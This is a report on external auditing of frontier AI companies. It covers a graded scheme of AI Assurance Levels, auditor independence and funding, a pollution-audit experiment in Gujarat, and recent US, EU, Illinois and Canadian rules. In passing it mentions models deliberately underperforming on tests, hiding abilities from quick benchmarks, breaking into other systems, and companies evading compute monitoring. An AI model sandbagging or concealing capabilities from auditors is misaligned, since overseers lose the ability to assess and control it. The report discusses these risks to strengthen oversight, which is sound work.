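Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. Suppose auditors spend a month on a company's public chatbot and find that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. Meanwhile, the company's researchers are using a newer, unreleased model that lacks these protections and can edit the company's own code. The finding about the chatbot is correct, but it would be an abstraction error to conclude from it that the company has its hacking risks under control.

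The same mistake can also arise if the company loosens a filter after the auditors leave, or combines components that are safe separately but dangerous together. Or the company might protect its public product well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on a poorly secured server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested.

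The proposal has auditors examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its computing time may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about. Examining governance can show auditors who wrote a safety document and what they stood to gain, which helps auditors decide how far to trust it.

Outside checkers found errors between the Space Shuttle's primary and backup software, which supports this broader scope. But a small team cannot examine a whole AI company in depth, so it has to decide which parts matter most.

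### The four levels

The cost estimates below are rough, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026. The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Who audits | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One evaluation organization or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
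| **AAL-2** (moderate) | Months, at least | One or more accredited organizations, with specialist subcontractors where needed | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3** (high) | Several years | Several accredited organizations, with a body that oversees them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| **AAL-4** (very high) | Continuous | Accredited auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

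At AAL-1, auditors send requests to several versions of a model and study the answers. They can see the model's written reasoning and switch some safety filters on and off. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, make a limited attempt to break the safeguards, read a few internal documents and interview key staff. They might discover that the model can write working attack code, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its stated policy. They would probably miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, and almost anything the company hid.

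AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can see some of the model's internal workings and test it with every safeguard removed. They also read safety cases, reports of past incidents, samples of training logs and records of how the company used its computing power. They repeat some of the company's own tests and look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. They compare the model's statistical "signature" with that of the version customers use, in case the company gave them a different model. An AAL-2 audit could expose sloppy safety work or a company that reported only its favorable results, but it could miss a secret training run, a sophisticated fraud or a problem outside the sample.

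At AAL-3, auditors have full access to every model, including weights and training data, and may investigate anything that concerns them. They watch major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring checks for changes in the models and in the use of computing power, and a certificate becomes invalid when something important changes. Auditors should detect most concealment, including any large undisclosed training run. Someone who compromised the monitoring system or the chip supply could still deceive them.

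AAL-4 is for cases where a well-funded company may be trying hard to cheat. The company's chips would produce cryptographic evidence of what they had run, and auditors would destroy a sample of the chips to look for tampering. Several separately chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, and whistleblowers could earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. These methods should reveal even fairly small secret training runs, though not those hidden by a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 audits could verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

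The cost estimate for AAL-4 looks low. NASA spent about as much around 1990 on outside checks of selected parts of the Shuttle's software. An AAL-4 audit would need several teams, continuous monitoring and technology that is not yet practical for frontier models.

The scale is most useful for showing what readers have to take on trust. After an AAL-1 audit, they mostly have to trust the company's own statements. After an AAL-2 audit, they have to assume that the auditors examined a representative sample and that the company was not actively deceiving them. After an AAL-3 audit, they have to trust that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-1 might satisfy a customer who already trusts the company, but it would not satisfy a rival government.

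### Confidence without severity

An Assurance Level measures how much confidence an audit's findings warrant, not how dangerous the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible, while a clean AAL-1 report could concern a model capable of enormous harm.

In IEEE 1012, the danger determines the integrity level, which determines the minimum checks. The Assurance Levels describe in detail the checks required at each level. They also tie the auditors' independence to the level, which IEEE 1012 mostly leaves to regulators and customers. But they don't include a method for determining the level from the danger.

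Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. For illustration, they count a company among the most advanced if, within the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They say higher levels may suit risks that people worry about more, or companies with strong incentives to cut corners. They deliberately don't specify which risks should require which level.

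Suppose one company has the best general-purpose model in the world but removed most of the biology from its training data. A second company has been five months behind for over a year, but its model is excellent at biology and could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Under the illustrative definition, the first company should get an AAL-2 audit and the second only AAL-1, even though the second company's model poses the greater risk of biological weapons.

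Whether the recommended minimum applies to a company also depends on its competitors. If the company falls more than a year behind the best of them, its model no longer counts as frontier AI and the minimum doesn't cover it, even though the model may be just as dangerous as before and more people may be using it.

When nobody has yet examined a model closely, its nearness to the frontier is still a reasonable proxy for danger, much as NASA uses a mission's cost. Brundage and colleagues accept that some specialized systems could be dangerous despite poor general scores, and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover them.

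The AI Assurance Levels proposal doesn't tie the independence of an audit to the danger of the product, but one of its own precedents does. Manufacturers of many products sold in the European Union may declare for themselves that they meet the safety rules, but for high-risk products, an accredited outside organization has to review the design and test it.

Without such a rule, or a regulator or customer who insists on a particular level, the company will probably choose the level itself. It could buy an AAL-1 audit of its most dangerous model and truthfully advertise that independent auditors had found no serious problems. The scale therefore can't serve as an integrity level by itself, but it could supply the checks for a scheme that already had some way of grading the danger.

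The names of the levels are also slightly misleading, because auditors can't decide in advance to finish with "moderate" confidence. An audit that followed every AAL-2 procedure might still justify very little confidence. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring auditors to report their reservations and the limits of their work.

### Independence at each level

The requirements for independence become stricter as the levels rise:

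| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| **AAL-2** | Waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, revenue from a range of clients, and disclosed terms of engagement |
| **AAL-3** | Payment from a source other than the audited company, stricter financial disclosure, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit |
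| **AAL-4** | Several separately chosen teams that do not depend on the same tools or people |

Full financial independence for auditors is required only from AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues did not consider feasible when they wrote. At AAL-2, the level they recommend for leading companies, a company can still pay its auditors.

The requirement for varied revenue is hard to meet in such a small industry. In other fields, a client may count as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were six AI companies paying equal fees would get almost 17 percent from each. It would have to find other work, or the field would have to accept a higher limit.

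Many of the people who understand frontier models also own shares in the companies that make them. Under the proposal, lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company they audit, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. A recent employee of the company could work on a narrow technical question but should not lead the audit.

Audit firms would also have to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. Before its accounting scandal, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an unwelcome finding could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. A similar conflict could arise for Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models and also helps sell them.

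Several of the proposed rules concern managerial independence. Auditors should choose their own methods, set the criteria for success and widen their inquiry if they find something worrying. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft, but the record should include their objections and the auditors' replies. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it.

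Evaluators have started with a more modest standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI and six other organizations founded in December 2025, published AEF-1, a baseline for independence, access and transparency. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's payment may not depend on its findings. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the standard does not require access to a company's development process, its underlying code or the people who built the system.

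*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) likewise argues for grading independence, which professional codes treat as something an auditor either has or lacks. It also warns that even independent auditors might use an AI agent that runs on the audited company's computers, uses its credentials, or is steered by the output of its tools. The same problem could affect the Assurance Levels, because Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize documents that are too sensitive for auditors to read. If the company controls that AI, it can influence what the auditors learn.

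### Who should pay?

Philanthropy and the AI companies themselves currently provide most of the funding for outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may start to "rubber stamp" its claims, even without meaning to. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers, and an industry-wide levy as alternative sources of funding. They don't choose among them, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026 toward replacing the current arrangement.

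The paper describes insurers as especially promising because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in this option. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, though, the insurer has little financial reason to find out whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. According to the paper, insurance will probably be more useful for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

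The best experimental evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed how auditors got work and were paid.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The rules contained sensible safeguards. Auditors needed particular qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for filing false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

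The audit market still worked badly. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but taking and analyzing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the samples.

The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

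- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee averaging 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

At the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which made the plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

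Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the whole difference, because some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings typically vary. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system account for part of that figure, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more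 than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate audits seem to have changed what plants did mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to a serious penalty.

### What the trial can tell AI auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial does not show how much changing only the source of payment would have helped. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomize them separately. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers and auditors might have started to collude over a longer period.

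The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that nobody needed an expensive trial to show independent auditors would do better. This is a fair criticism of the trial as a test of auditing in general, but it is less persuasive for frontier AI, where companies still generally choose their own outside testers and sometimes pay them.

Gujarat's regulator evidently found the results useful. In 2012 it approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic experts, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research.

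Some of the changes would be hard to copy. The engineers could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney about ten days later and compare it with a legal limit. A frontier model may have changed by then, and nobody has agreed on a limit for most of its risks. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, enough to assign them at random. With only a handful of AI evaluators, random assignment could send experts on deceptive models to examine a company's biological safeguards. Auditors also need time to understand a complex company, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

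The rechecks are easier to adapt. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This new body could have a second team repeat part of an audit with the same access. The Gujarat trial tentatively supports this idea. After the engineers rechecked a firm's work at a plant under the old system, the firm's reports on other plants under that system became more accurate.

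Gujarat already had certification, limits on each team's work and mandatory rotation, but these safeguards did not produce honest reports while the plants still hired and paid the auditors. This is the trial's most troubling lesson for AI, because AAL-2 relies on similar safeguards. AI evaluators may care more about their reputations than the sellers of cheap pollution audits, but so did the large accounting firms, and this did not protect Enron's investors.

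### Cost, staff and secrets

Even a $1 million audit is cheap compared with developing a frontier model, but a small company might abandon a product if it had to pay for one. Audits also take time from a company's safety staff. If only careful companies volunteer, they spend money and staff time that their less careful competitors save. Brundage and colleagues hope that automation will make audits cheaper and that nearly all frontier companies will eventually take part.

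A shortage of auditors may be a harder problem than cost. The specialized nonprofits and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI safety at the start of 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Brundage told Fortune that accounting and testing firms could enter the business or that new companies could form. The proposal he coauthored also includes training academics to help.

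Product testing shows that strong demand can create an industry of competent laboratories, but that industry took decades to develop. An AAL-2 auditor may have only a few months to understand an entire AI company, far less time than IBM's new employees needed to understand the Shuttle's software. If governments or customers demanded more audits than competent people could perform, the result would probably be bad audits.

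Companies also have legitimate reasons to worry that an auditor who can examine a model's weights might leak them or become a target for people who want to steal them. The proposal borrows ordinary precautions from other industries, such as background checks, on-site work and dividing sensitive information among several auditors. These seem adequate for AAL-2.

The higher levels need better technology. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a company could use one to prove something about its model while keeping the weights secret, but doing this at scale still takes too much computation. The nonprofit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, has tried a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's test questions. So far, they have used it only on small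 models that were not in commercial use.

Secrecy also limits what readers can check. A company's board would get the full report, and some regulators might too, but the public would usually get only a summary. The auditors would confirm that the summary was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove. This is better than letting the company write its own summary unchecked, but most people would still have to judge the auditors instead of the evidence.

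### More than a checklist

Companies can learn to satisfy a checklist without becoming safer. If auditors always use the same hacking test, for instance, a developer can train its model to do well on that test. But if auditors can choose any method they like, a company may look for an auditor whose audits are easy to pass. Brundage and colleagues want audits to have fixed goals and flexible methods, and to include unscripted attacks like those companies already commission against their computer networks. Whether this works depends on whether the proposed oversight body can tell a creative audit from a lenient one.

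Many AI "audits" don't yet resemble audits in other fields. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found that more than 66 percent were only concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. The review concluded that these efforts were closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds that none of the schemes it reviews, including the Assurance Levels, would test whether the people at an AI company understand what they are building. AAL-2 auditors interview staff, but about how they make decisions. As AI does more of a company's research, an employee might follow every step of the release procedure and approve an AI-designed change without being able to explain what the change does, and an auditor who checked only the procedure would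 not notice.

### Beyond AAL-1

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR had seen the unredacted report, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

It is unclear whether any audit had fully met the requirements of AAL-2 by December 2026. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI has planned some pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor.

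The METR team inside Anthropic comes close to AAL-2 in its access and financial independence, but its first major assessment covered only how much AI was accelerating the company's research. An AAL-2 audit would examine the company's practices more broadly and check most or all of its safety cases. The METR team could eventually do something like this if Anthropic also allowed it to investigate biological risks, security and the company's release decisions.

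## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits of AI

An AI company can choose a shallow audit for its most dangerous model unless a government or customer demands more. Governments have begun to set requirements, but these mostly cover whether outsiders check the company's work at all, and much less how thorough the check must be or who pays the auditors.

The White House has a voluntary accord with six AI companies, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Canada has a directive on automated decisions in its own government, which is older and covers much humbler software but comes closest to IEEE's practice of matching the checks to the stakes. These three are already in effect:

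| | White House Accord | EU code of practice | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers outside checking** | Signing the Accord | Having a model with "systemic risk", unless an exemption applies | Automating a government decision with at least a moderate impact |
| **Does the checking deepen with the stakes?** | No rule for this | Only as a general principle | Yes, though in few steps |
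| **Who chooses the checkers** | The company | The company | The government department |
| **Who gets the findings** | A committee of the company's board | The company, which passes available reports to the EU's AI Office | The department, which publishes at least a summary |
| **What follows a bad result** | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem | The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and regulators can intervene | Officials decide whether to go ahead |

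Illinois has also passed a law that requires annual audits, but only from 2028. A draft federal bill would license organizations to do such audits.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of protection:

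1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
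4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer gives auditors a route around the managers who want to launch, which Intermetrics lacked on the Space Shuttle. If the head of product development dislikes a warning, the auditor can take it to directors who do not run that department. But those directors owe loyalty to the company, and much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. None of the four layers sends the findings to the government or the public.

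The Accord also requires every signatory to have an outside auditor, whether or not its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It does not require a deeper audit for a model that could. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the six signatories.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, so a company that ignores its auditor faces no stated penalty. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. The commission would be an obvious agency to investigate a company that falsely advertised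 that it had passed an audit.

### Auditors before standards

The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3, 2026, the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, and agreed on several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
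|---|---|
| **December 31, 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| | Hire an external auditor |
| | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| **January 31, 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably use. Starting early could help if the auditors can criticize a weak draft, much as NASA wants its independent checkers to join a project before the requirements are final. But the company might already have decided what the auditors will check by the time they arrive.

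These are also "internal standards", so each company can write its own. Suppose one company requires staff to confirm that a model is cut off from the internet before every hacking test, while another only requires them to review the records of such tests once a month. Auditors could verify that both companies follow their standards perfectly, but that would not validate the standards themselves. At the second company, a model could still break into a hospital's computers without anyone noticing for weeks.

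The Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. The board committees could therefore hold their January meetings with no completed audit to discuss. The White House's statement, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, only commits the companies to "aim" for those meetings. A company could meet every deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, writing a short standard and scheduling a meeting. Whether the Accord leads to serious audits will depend mostly on the contracts with auditors, which the companies have not promised to publish.

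### The complaint that nobody has defined independence

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the Accord but objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

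She describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs some tests and writes a favorable report. If the evaluator's firm also helped design the controls, it is partly grading its own work. If the scope left out the biggest risks, customers may take a limited finding as an endorsement of the whole system. In her harder case, an evaluator finds a serious security flaw that the developer disputes. The board can respond properly only if the evaluator describes the flaw accurately despite pressure to soften the report.

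Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, published methods, and independent reviews of the auditors' work. She also recommends accreditation in some cases. As an example of progress, she cites a joint offering from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. It combines an ordinary examination of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

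Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, so stricter rules could bring it customers and keep out cheaper rivals. Another auditor acknowledges this benefit in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects the public and also keeps careful auditors from being undercut.

The complaint can still be valid even though the people making it have an interest in the matter. The Accord's four layers don't clearly prevent Anthropic from naming Accenture, which helps sell Anthropic's models, as its independent auditor. NASA's definition of independence was similarly weak, since Intermetrics met it while taking direction from the Shuttle program.

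The commercial interest matters more when judging the proposed remedy. Accreditation can show that auditors are competent, but it doesn't make them independent of the clients who pay them. Gujarat certified its pollution auditors and still got false reports until someone other than the audited companies chose and paid them. Desai asks auditors to disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, which is much easier for an existing firm than giving up payment by the companies it audits.

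In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler (2026) raises the broader objection that the Accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Even an auditor with no financial ties to a company can do little about a risk the company has excluded from the audit.

### The case for starting with loose terms

Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that the Accord "is a start" and would not be the companies' only step. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also considers the Accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that leaves questions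 unanswered.

There is a reasonable argument for this approach. Six competitors signed a two-page document and, about two months later, accepted a deadline for hiring auditors. Negotiating a detailed document might have taken them years. Few people have audited a frontier AI company, so anyone writing a detailed rule now would largely be guessing which tests matter. A first round of imperfect audits would provide some of the experience that ISO/IEC/IEEE require before anyone defines integrity levels for a field.

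Trump offered a different reason for leaving the companies to police themselves. He said it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. This is a good argument for giving auditors more time and access rather than relying on the developers, who don't fully understand their models either and have more reason to overlook a problem.

The lack of experience is also a much better reason for loose rules about methods than for loose rules about independence. Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether a model is hiding an ability, but engineers and accountants have known for decades that auditors shouldn't depend on the goodwill of the people they audit. The companies could leave the methods open while agreeing now that their auditors will do no consulting for them and can publish their main findings.

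Loose audit terms can also be hard to tighten later. Once companies have auditors they like, and auditors have clients they want to keep, both have a reason to resist stricter terms. Gujarat took almost two decades to change how it assigned and paid its auditors. The companies could reduce this risk by disclosing each auditor's scope, fees and right to publish from the start, so that outsiders could at least see how the early audits differ.

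Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harms. Liability could make audits more honest, even without rules defining them, because a company that might have to pay for a disaster would want to know about its problems. But it could also make companies reluctant to commission an audit that would later serve as evidence against them.

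### The European rule and its two exemptions

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to use outside evaluators.

That requirement comes from the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused but has since signed the Accord, which asks for an outside auditor in far less detail.

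Signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant field and adequate security, and signatories must give them enough access, information, time and resources.

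A company can do without external evaluators in two situations.

The first exemption applies when the new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code came out. The company must show that the new model does no better than the older one on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, and that there is no other known reason to expect more danger. This spares a company from commissioning a full evaluation of every small, cheap version of an existing product. It rarely helps with flagship models, which usually score higher than their predecessors. But the comparison relies on the company's own quick tests, so a model that hides an ability from them could go without the deeper tests that might have revealed it.

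The second is when the company can't find anyone suitable. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody qualified takes the job, the company may continue but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exemption may be unavoidable because so few evaluators are available. The terms a company offers also affect how many evaluators accept. If a company offers two weeks of access to one version of a model and insists on approving the report, good evaluators might decline, and the company could then proceed without them. A stricter rule would require the company to publish the terms it offered, so that readers could tell whether evaluators were scarce or the terms were unattractive.

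In both situations, the company must justify the exemption in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it did use outside evaluators, it must explain why it chose them and include any available reports. It must also respect confidentiality and let the evaluators control the publication of their findings. METR had less control over its review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, because Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication.

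The code also provides for checks after release. Companies are supposed to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, to the model's written reasoning and, where one exists, to a version with the fewest safeguards. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too. These later checks matter because users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after the original testing ends.

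Under the principle of proportionality in the code's preamble, companies should examine greater risks more closely, but the code does not list the checks required at each level of risk. Outside evaluation is mostly either required or not, so the same basic duty can apply to a model slightly more capable than its predecessor and to one that might help a novice start an epidemic.

If an evaluator finds something alarming, the company first decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance. If the risk is not acceptable, the company has promised to reduce it before going ahead, which may mean delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model. Under the Act, the Commission can run its own evaluations, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Outside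 evaluators can't order restrictions, withdrawals or fines, but a company that hides a bad finding risks having to explain it to the Commission.

### Illinois: an audit every year

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed an Illinois act that requires annual audits from 2028. Unlike the Accord's signatories, companies covered by a state law can't withdraw when an audit becomes inconvenient. The 2028 start also gives auditors about a year and a half to recruit and train staff, whereas the six companies in the Accord have given themselves less than a month after setting the deadline to hire someone.

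Auditors can usefully check once a year how an AI company protects its models from theft, who can stop a release, and whether employees can report problems safely. Models change much faster than these arrangements do. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic had to judge three successive versions of Claude Mythos against its higher biology threshold, and an auditor who visited each January would have examined none of them before release.

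The US Air Force avoids this problem with nuclear weapon software by requiring new checks when the software changes. A comparable rule for AI could require an audit each year and another whenever a model crosses a capability threshold. The annual audit would catch slow decay in the company's practices, and the additional audit would come when the danger had increased. The additional audit would need to finish before the model's release, which would make it much less popular with companies.

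The Illinois requirement may not last until 2028. Congress has tried several times to override state AI laws, and a successful attempt could remove the requirement before the first audit.

### A federal draft that would license auditors

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated June 2, 2026, would address who is qualified to audit AI by having the government license "independent verification organizations" to conduct audits and assessments. Other sections cover transparency and whistleblower protection.

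The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark had proposed a more ambitious version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wanted, such as an acceptable accident rate, and license private organizations to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these organizations but could choose which. The organizations would compete to find cheaper and better methods, so the government would not have to write detailed technical rules that soon became outdated.

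Licensing gives the government a power over auditors that the Accord does not, because an auditor that approves a dangerous company could lose its license. That threat is only credible if officials can recognize a bad audit, which would require them to repeat some of the work. Revoking a license is also hard when only three or four organizations can do the audits.

Licensing doesn't prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, either, if they still choose and pay the auditors themselves.

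The draft's prospects looked poor in the fall of 2026. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier report from the House's AI task force. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will have to start again.

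### Canada: more review as the impact rises

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. It applies to federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit or a visa. Before a department starts using such a system, it has to fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score puts the system at one of four levels, and the requirements increase with the level:

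| Level | Likely impact of the decisions | Outside expert review | Who makes the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | The system may | None |
| **II** | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | At least one expert | The system may | None |
| **III** | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A person | The department's top official |
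| **IV** | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The experts can come from another government body, a university, a nonprofit or a specialized company. A department can also meet the requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Since 2023, the department has had to publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use.

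Suppose a department builds a program that recommends whether to cut off someone's disability payments. People could lose their homes because of a wrong decision, so the program scores 55 percent, which puts it at level III. An outside expert must review the program, the department's top official must approve it, and an employee must make each final decision. A similar program that only decides which office should answer a letter might be at level I, which requires no outside review.

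This is much closer to IEEE 1012 than anything the Accord or the European code requires. It also requires no estimate of the likelihood of a software error, though the questionnaire covers the system's complexity and data.

The scheme is less demanding than it looks. Levels II and III require the same number of experts, and the second expert at level IV doesn't have to be any more independent than the first. The department chooses its reviewers and may pay them, and they have no power to stop a system they criticize.

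The department also answers the questions that determine the level. If it earns at least 80 percent of the available points for measures that reduce risk, such as consultation and data quality checks, the directive lowers the impact score by 15 percent. The disability program's score would then fall from 55 percent to about 47 percent, moving it from level III to level II. Good precautions are a sensible reason to expect less harm, but at level II the program would no longer need the top official's approval, and the software could cut off payments without a person who might notice a mistake.

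The immigration department, for example, rated its system for sorting visitor visa applications at level II. The system identifies straightforward applications and can approve their eligibility automatically, while officers handle the others. The rating seems defensible for an automatic approval, but an applicant whose case goes to an officer may wait longer, and the department judges how much this matters while also wanting faster processing.

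Compliance has been patchy. In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues published a register of about 300 automated tools that the federal government had used or tried. Departments had published only about 20 impact assessments. The gap overstates the number of violations, because many of the tools didn't make decisions about people, and the directive at first covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020. But an outsider couldn't easily tell whether a tool without a published assessment was exempt or the department had failed to do one.

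The published assessments are still useful. A lawyer whose client was refused a visa can look up how the department rated the software and challenge a particular answer. Nobody can do this with the Accord, which has no ratings, or with an AI company's decision to commission a shallow audit. Canada's task is also easier, since each assessment covers one kind of decision that a known department makes about identifiable people.

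## Applying an integrity-level table to a frontier model

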